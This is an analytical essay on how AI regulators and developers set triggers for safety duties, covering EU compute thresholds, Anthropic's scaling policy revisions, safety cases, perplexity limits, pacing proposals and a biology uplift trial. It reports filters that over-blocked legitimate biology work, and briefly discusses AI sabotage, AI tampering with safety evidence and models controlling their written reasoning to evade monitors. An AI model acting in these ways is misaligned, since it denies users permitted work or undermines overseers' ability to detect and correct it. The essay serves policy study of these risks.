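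Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose at all. For models that generate language, images or video, the Commission currently uses another compute threshold, 10^23 operations, as a guide. Burden and colleagues would instead assess ability in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They rate each test question by how much of an ability it demands, so a result indicates how hard a problem the model can handle. This is more informative than the share of questions it got right, because the test might have been easy.

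The evaluator then has to combine the four results, and the choice of average can decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.2 in the fourth. The ordinary average is 0.73, the geometric mean is 0.62 and the harmonic mean, which is lowered most by a weak area, is 0.48. With a pass mark of 0.6, the model is general-purpose by the first two averages but not by the third. Burden and colleagues set no pass mark and prescribe no average, so a regulator would still have to choose both. Their method also does not measure danger, since a model can be general without being risky.

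### Where the line stands now

Pressure to move the 10^25 threshold began before the duties took effect. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contained such a mechanism, so perhaps they doubted it would work. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act adopted under powers in the original law.

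By April 2026 the European Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. When enforcement began in August, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced no new threshold and named no designated model. The threshold therefore appears to remain at 10^25 FLOP.

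Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare many developers like Heron from having to rebut the presumption. It would also leave more capable models below the threshold, where only designation can cover them, so the case for raising it depends on how well designation works.

### Whether the presumption hardens into the rule

Critics of such a design can argue that the corrections have little effect in practice. If rebuttal is too burdensome and designation hardly ever happens, the EU has a plain compute threshold with some extra procedure.

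Rebuttal looks unattractive. DLA Piper describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary, and notes that it is hard to prove that unexpected abilities have not emerged and will not. A company may also dislike telling a regulator that its new model is unexceptional while telling customers the opposite.

Suppose the duties cost Heron's developer €3 million a year, the developer will sell the model for two years, and a decision on its rebuttal takes six months. A successful rebuttal would save €4.5 million over the remaining 18 months. With a 20% chance of success, the expected saving is €0.9 million, so the developer won't bring a case that costs €1 million to prepare. If every developer in this position makes the same calculation, the presumption becomes absolute for them in practice, even if the Commission never refuses a rebuttal.

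Designation is limited instead by staff capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. If a serious evaluation took four people six weeks, the whole unit could complete about 78 a year. Kumar and Manning expected about 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026. Not all of them will be on sale in Europe, but checking those above the threshold could easily leave nobody to look for models below it that should be designated. The scientific panel has 60 experts who could help, though it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

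The objection is therefore plausible, but there is too little public evidence to confirm it. A lack of successful rebuttals might mean only that most models above the line belong there, and the Commission has had its full powers for just four months. If designation failed, Wren would go untested, which would matter more than a failure of rebuttal that only cost companies like Heron's some money. Unlike the 2005 Act's presumption of capacity, which protects the person it applies to, the EU's presumption protects the public, but only from models above the line.

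A benchmark score could make both corrections easier. The Commission could let the presumption fall automatically when a model scores well below the reference model under supervised testing, and require notice from any developer whose model scores above it, whatever the compute. Heron's developer would then need a few days of testing instead of a legal argument. Wren's developer would have to notify the Commission if the model were strong across the board. If Wren were excellent at hacking but ordinary at everything else, its score would not trigger notice, and the Commission would still have to find the model itself.

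## The case for safety arguments and progress measures instead of fixed lines

Good benchmarks soon become too easy, so a regulator that relied on them would have to keep choosing new ones. Some developers go further and conclude that nobody can say far in advance which tests will matter. They would have each developer keep arguing that its models are safe as the models and the evidence change. Some would also measure how fast AI is improving and slow it down when it improves too fast.

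The main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It was the first published safety policy of its kind, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy's revisions show what happened when a company tried to keep to tests and promises it had fixed in advance.

### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

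Version 1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of ability with safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The policy set exact testing rules, which required a full round of tests every three months, 1% of compute for elicitation, and a margin of sixfold further scaling between a model that passed and the dangerous level.

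A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules. The policy's public log (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic elicitation techniques. In one field, testers had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold margin because they could not predict it confidently with their methods. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

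One of the lines also turned out to be in the wrong place. Version 1 required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company later decided that this ability, at the level first chosen, did not call for those safeguards. Version 2, from October 2024, therefore made the ability a checkpoint that only prompted more testing.

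Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy retained the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped the tests specified in advance. Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from every threshold. Anthropic said that preset tests can miss new risks or be triggered well before a model is dangerous, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

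Under this rule, a developer whose model fails a listed test must also explain why the failure is good evidence of safety. That becomes harder as models improve. In March 2025 Anthropic set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3 of its policy.

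A sceptic could say that Anthropic dropped the line just as its models came close to it. Anthropic's admission also supports a different but compatible reading, that the line had stopped working because nobody could tell which side of it a model was on.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the rewrite. If a careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

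The policy therefore has two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model has moved to the second list, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The policy drops the general promise to pause, but Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

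Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes four thresholds. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them, or which safeguards will be enough. Instead, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold.

| Threshold | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|
| **Known weapons:** AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
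| **New weapons:** AI replaces the few hundred specialists whose skill is now the main barrier to inventing such weapons | The same, for well-funded teams with expert staff |
| **Sabotage:** AI has enough access and independence to make a later catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| **Automated research:** AI replaces or dramatically speeds up large teams of top researchers | The same for users backed by leading states and for malicious insiders, and the AI itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

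The last argument has to cover insiders as senior as the chief executive. It also has to allow for the possibility that AI systems, which may be doing much of the safety research by then, have tampered with the evidence.

None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Earlier versions of the policy listed cyber operations as under assessment without setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and guessed that Anthropic had come to see a cyber catastrophe as unlikely. Version 3.4 came out after Mythos Preview's success in the simulated corporate attack and still has no cyber threshold. Anthropic can discuss cyber risk in its reports, since the four thresholds are only the minimum they must cover. But a duty to argue for safety can leave out a danger just as a list of capability thresholds can, because somebody has to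 decide which dangers the argument must address.

### How a safety case works

Engineers in other industries already write arguments of this kind, which they call safety cases. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* gives aviation and nuclear power as examples. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model may be safe on the developer's monitored servers but unsafe if anyone can download it.

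Suppose a developer argues that releasing a model will not make a biological attack significantly more likely, because the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and monitors catch 95% of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, 1% × 5%, or one request in 2,000, gets through. A reviewer would ask whether they are independent. If the tricks that get past the refusals also get past the monitors half the time, one request in 200 gets through, which is ten times as many. Testing each safeguard separately against a pass mark would not reveal this problem. Once the reviewer found it, the developer would have to add a safeguard or find better evidence.

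In its September guidelines for frontier training, which cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of model misbehavior, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepted that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. Frontier developers have to argue about a model nobody has used before, without the decades of records on how parts fail that aircraft designers can draw on.

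Anthropic would like outside bodies, probably under national regulation, to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. It would spare smaller companies where possible. Even this approach therefore needs a trigger to determine who must make an argument, and that trigger could easily depend on company size or compute again.

For now, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer judge the company's own arguments. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public report that readers can't assess it.

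### A trigger based on the rate of progress

The automated research threshold is unusual because a model can cross it without passing any particular test. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also treat it as met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

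Anthropic illustrates the doubling with "effective scale-up", which is growth in compute multiplied by improvement in algorithms. If developers use three times as much compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the yearly effective scale-up is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold scale-up in one year would be only about a third faster than normal, because 9^1.32 is about 18.

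The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If a developer bought enough chips to increase its compute 27-fold while algorithms improved threefold as usual, the result would also be 81-fold, but the threshold would not be met because spending would explain the increase.

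The July revision settled a more difficult case. Suppose human researchers are running out of ideas, so the yearly scale-up would fall to 3-fold without AI but stays at 9-fold with its help. AI has then doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this doubling, because a steady overall trend gives no strong reason to expect further acceleration. This rule suits a trigger for runaway progress, but it lets AI account for half of all progress without triggering anything.

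Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough either, because progress need not speed up in proportion. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but new code may have to wait for chips to be tested on.

A rate-of-progress trigger can respond to abilities that nobody thought to test for. But there is no agreed measure of overall AI ability, and deciding whether automation caused a speed-up requires guessing what would have happened without it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one year. Readers weren't sure whether this referred to AI abilities or to researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has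 proven difficult to operationalize".

### Perplexity as a shared measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a measure that all developers could use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing models by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next, and its log-perplexity is based on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

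log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would score 0.51.

OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models score between about 0.70 and 0.68. A developer would take 11 months to cross that range at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one.

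Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) surpasses humans, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

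OpenAI's proposal combines a line on general ability, which determines when developers must stop, with a safety argument, which determines when they may continue. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the limits could loosen as safety methods and human capabilities improve. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's post, concludes that there are in effect no limits. That goes a little too far, because a limit that developers can relax only by agreement still restrains them until they agree. But OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit.

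Perplexity per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total score of 84. If one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 140, they score 0.70 and 0.60 per token. A limit at 0.65 would stop only the second developer. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting the measure was not hard.

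More seriously, perplexity measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length, so a perplexity limit would have missed it. The sevenfold acceleration is also a poor guide to overall progress, because AI advanced quickly in other respects during the years when perplexity improved slowly. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's test sample was small.

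Even so, perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute line. More efficient training methods can improve a model a great deal without using more operations, and its perplexity would reflect that improvement.

### A waiting period before models help build their successors

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected to any limit on the models that companies train. He argued that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force, so abilities could jump once it ended. He would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models.

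Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a delay of this kind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined possible legislation consisting of risk assessments; testing and auditing; outside evaluators working inside companies; speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors; and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

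The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. The wait applies even if no one has found a dangerous ability in the model, but someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier.

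Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a published forecasting model of AI development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped pacing would gain a year or two. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The figures depend on a single forecasting model, but this reason is convincing whatever the exact numbers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether.

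A wait could still be useful for examining a model before it helps to build the next one. Fourteen days looks short for that too. After OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, it needed 25 days to confirm it, which a 60-day wait would have covered.

### Whether outsiders can tell that a company broke its promise

The main objection to replacing fixed lines with arguments is that nobody can check a duty to make a "strong argument" the way they can check a waiting period. Anyone who knows when training ended and when research use began can tell whether the company waited 14 days. Similarly, Anthropic could report in 2024 that its tests were three days late only because version 1 of its policy had set a date.

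Version 3.4 still sets deadlines for some duties. For example, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report assessing the overall risk from its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but the policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from that review, so the reviewer would catch a late report but wouldn't judge whether its argument was sound.

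Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI but not on its behalf, are also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, they argue, but admitting to high risk in a report and defending deployment anyway will draw much less. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

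Williams and Freund reply that promises a company won't keep are worse. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the policy's second version, this clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. If Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and relied on the clause, it would have had a reason to play down the risk that its own models added. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be so burdensome. Williams and Freund therefore prefer an open admission, and came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first.

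This argument gives a company good reason to drop an unconditional promise to pause, but much weaker reason to leave the tests open. A company could promise something modest and still say in advance how others can tell whether it kept that promise. For example, it could commit to publishing a full analysis within 30 days if a model completes a named attack simulation in three runs out of ten. If a better test became available, the company could add it without dropping the old one.

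The collective action problem is also a reason for rules that bind every company, since a developer that stops under a common rule does not fall behind. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. Amodei's outline of legislation is a step toward that. OpenAI has also asked governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop.

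## How often each kind of trigger misclassifies a model

Shared safety thresholds help only if they identify the right models. Developers can usually count training operations to within about 30%, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. A capability test measures something much closer to the danger, but its result depends on how often the testers run it, how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the model was trained on the questions.

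### How fast a compute line drifts

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at 10^25 operations because models trained with that much compute have just become able to do something dangerous. If the compute needed for that ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years developers need 10^25 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, the chips for that run cost about $260,000 instead of $7 million. Any model trained with between 3.7 × 10^23 and 10^25 operations could then have the ability without reaching the threshold.

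The usual estimate of algorithmic progress in pre-training is 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, including one from the research group Epoch AI and one from Amodei, all roughly 3-fold or 4-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold.

The figures are much higher when they include the training that follows pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025, including only those that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar comparison and found a median of about 10-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 400-fold, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

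| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Compute for the same ability after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Usual estimate for pre-training | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 × 10^22 |
| 16-fold | Median in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | Weighted average in the same analysis | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The bottom row can't be right as a three-year forecast. A single A100 chip performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in under two days, and it is hard to believe that so little compute will soon be enough to train a model that matches one trained with 10^25 operations. The analysis forecasts about a 20-fold reduction in the compute needed for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, which is too wide to write into a law.

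Tracking only the record-setting models also raises the estimate. Some may have been trained on a larger model's answers, and the count leaves out the larger model's training. Still, a regulator worried about missed crossings should care about the record-setters, because even one dangerous small model matters. A regulator who wants to know what share of small models are dangerous should use a lower rate, since most developers are less efficient.

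Small training runs seem to have gained less from better data and methods than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that efficiency gains depend on scale. It attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the adoption of the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. A yearly rate measured on large runs may therefore overstate what someone with a few chips can do.

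If the ability first appears in a model trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute, the minimum compute needed to produce it falls to a tenth of the threshold in about two years if it shrinks 3-fold a year, and in about nine months if it shrinks 20-fold a year. A compute threshold therefore classifies models fairly well when a danger is new and only the largest models pose it, but becomes less accurate after that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how, if software improves fast enough, novices could afford to train a model that helps them make a biological weapon soon after the first frontier model can do so.

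For a fixed danger, needless triggers should become rarer over time, because a model that barely crosses the compute threshold in 2029 will be more capable than one that barely crossed it in 2026, but missed crossings become more common. The EU's presumption is meant to identify the most advanced models, so its needless triggers become more common and its missed crossings rarer. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described 10^25 FLOP as the frontier.

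### How well compute predicts what a model can do

Patel and Han compared small models trained with the same number of operations, so compute could not explain any of the differences in their scores. The choice of data and training method accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

Two commercial models with roughly the same pre-training loss, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pre-training loss does not reflect this stage of training.

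SB 53 counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, so its compute count would reflect some of the difference between two such models. But it counts every operation equally, and an operation used in reinforcement learning may not add as much ability as one used in pre-training. It also excludes computing done when the model is used.

The best capability scores began to rise faster as these methods spread. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A rule-maker who used the models of 2022 and 2023 to estimate what a given amount of training compute could do would have underestimated later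 models.

Pre-training has improved faster since early 2026, but it is unclear how much of the improvement an operation count would have captured. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures and put the break in February. If OpenAI found more efficient methods, its models got better without using more operations, and the capability of models at a given compute threshold rose unusually fast this year. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, instead attributes the improvement to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pre-training for two years. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary research all at once and ran several larger training runs, so operation counts would have risen along with capability. A regulator would need each model's operation count as well as its loss to tell these explanations apart.

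*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that two general capability indices show no break corresponding to the faster fall in loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

Forecasters don't assume that compute is the best predictor of capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well models carry out long tasks with tools, some based on compute and others on release date. Release date is a serious alternative to compute, even though it doesn't reflect how a developer built a particular model. *Beyond Training* still describes compute thresholds as useful for a first screening of models at the training stage, and nothing here contradicts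 that. The evidence gives much less support for treating a model below the threshold as safe.

### How capability tests go wrong

Chance is the simplest source of error. Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated attack on 10% of its attempts. If testers run ten attempts, all ten will fail 35% of the time (0.9^10), and the testers will wrongly record that the model cannot do it. With 30 attempts, this happens 4% of the time. But an attacker can try thousands of times, so even a 1% success rate may matter. Testers need about 300 consecutive failures to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

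Small samples also make trends hard to read. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and later in 6 of 10. If its true success rate was 45% both times, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. More attempts would fix this, and computer time is fairly cheap, but adding attempts is much harder when each one needs a team of biologists for two days.

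Weak elicitation can produce a larger error, and more attempts don't fix it. METR's *Notes* (2026) describes an experiment on how well models can control what they write in their reasoning when told to, which matters because companies read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. METR's researchers gave four models a small amount of fine-tuning and tested them on tasks unlike the training examples. The average score rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. A tester who skipped the fine-tuning would have measured about a third of the ability, and would have put the average below a 5% threshold instead of above it. Other abilities may respond less to fine-tuning, so the factor of three is not a general estimate.

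Test conditions matter in the same way. Epoch AI found acceleration on every measure except one, an index built from unusual machine-learning problems. In that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such tight conditions. A real attacker could allow the model more attempts and give it tools.

Test questions that a model saw in training have the opposite effect, making needless triggers more likely. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarises a METR analysis of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI agents have contributed improvements, but the ideas may already have been in their training data, from public code or published papers, so it is difficult to tell invention from recall. This distinction matters a great deal for a research threshold but less for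 a hacking threshold, because a model that has memorised an attack can still use it against anybody who hasn't installed the fix.

A test that every new model passes can no longer separate a model just over the threshold from one far beyond it, and a developer who relies on it can never rule the ability out. New tests have to be harder, which usually means longer and more expensive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on abilities relevant to AI research, describes them in the rest of its title as abilities that "are getting harder to measure".

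Even an accurate score on a fresh test may be a poor guide to how a model performs in real work. METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured in its own. The gap is very large, though the exact ratios deserve little weight because the benchmark figures were converted from a general index.

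These comparisons suggest that benchmarks trigger duties needlessly. But the comparisons come from ordinary engineering, where a fix has to be tidy and easy for colleagues to maintain. Malicious code only has to work once, so the same result may not hold for it.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Tests are an especially poor guide to the real danger of biological weapons, because a model may outperform experts on written questions and still be unable to help a beginner with lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

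The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use AI models, it randomly assigned 77 people to use the models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, using only harmless materials, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

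The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did better on some of the other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with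 a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The trial leaves open whether AI helps novices make viruses. Given a 6.6% success rate with the internet alone, the results are consistent with a success rate with AI of anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. They are evidence against a tripling of the success rate but not against a doubling, and doubling an attacker's chance of success would double the expected harm. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

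The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so novices with more practice might have got more help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models date from the summer of 2025, so the result doesn't rule anything out about models from late 2026.

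The trial is still the best evidence of its kind because it measured what people did, whereas most tests measure what a model writes. In a survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27%, so they expected much more help than the trial detected. Companies that rely on written tests alone are likely to overestimate what beginners can do with a model, at least while the hard part is manual skill.

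### How companies decide when the tests cannot

Anthropic had to make such a decision a month before the trial began. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3), which are meant for models that can significantly help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

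The trial, in which participants could use Opus 4, makes a very large benefit to novices less likely, but it can't show whether the precaution was triggered needlessly. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 treated roughly a fivefold improvement with the model's help as a significant additional risk, and 2.8-fold or less as acceptable. The upper end of the trial's interval, 2.62, is below both figures. But Anthropic set them for a test that scored written plans, and a model that improves plans by a given amount may not produce the same improvement in lab work.

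Even a well-meaning company's precautions can block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the biology filters on Claude Fable 5, a later model, were stopping so much legitimate work that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85%. Since it could do this while still blocking the riskiest fields, such as virology and toxicology, most of the earlier blocks had presumably stopped harmless questions.

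Anthropic's higher threshold, which it calls CB-2, concerns new weapons and well-funded teams of experts. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had responded differently to doubt about Opus 4, by acting as if that model had crossed the lower threshold.

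gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that such gaps in measurement bias companies towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would shift the balance towards caution. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the same article notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to both thresholds. A missed crossing does less damage when the safeguards are already in place.

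In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's account of its tests. Participants, including teams of experts, had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model. Graders then estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in the time without the model. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

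The time saved had nearly doubled, but the verdict stayed the same. That may well be right, since saving time on a plan that wouldn't work doesn't help an attacker much. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what number would have changed it. He also expects a sudden jump at some point, when somebody finds a way around the models' present weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

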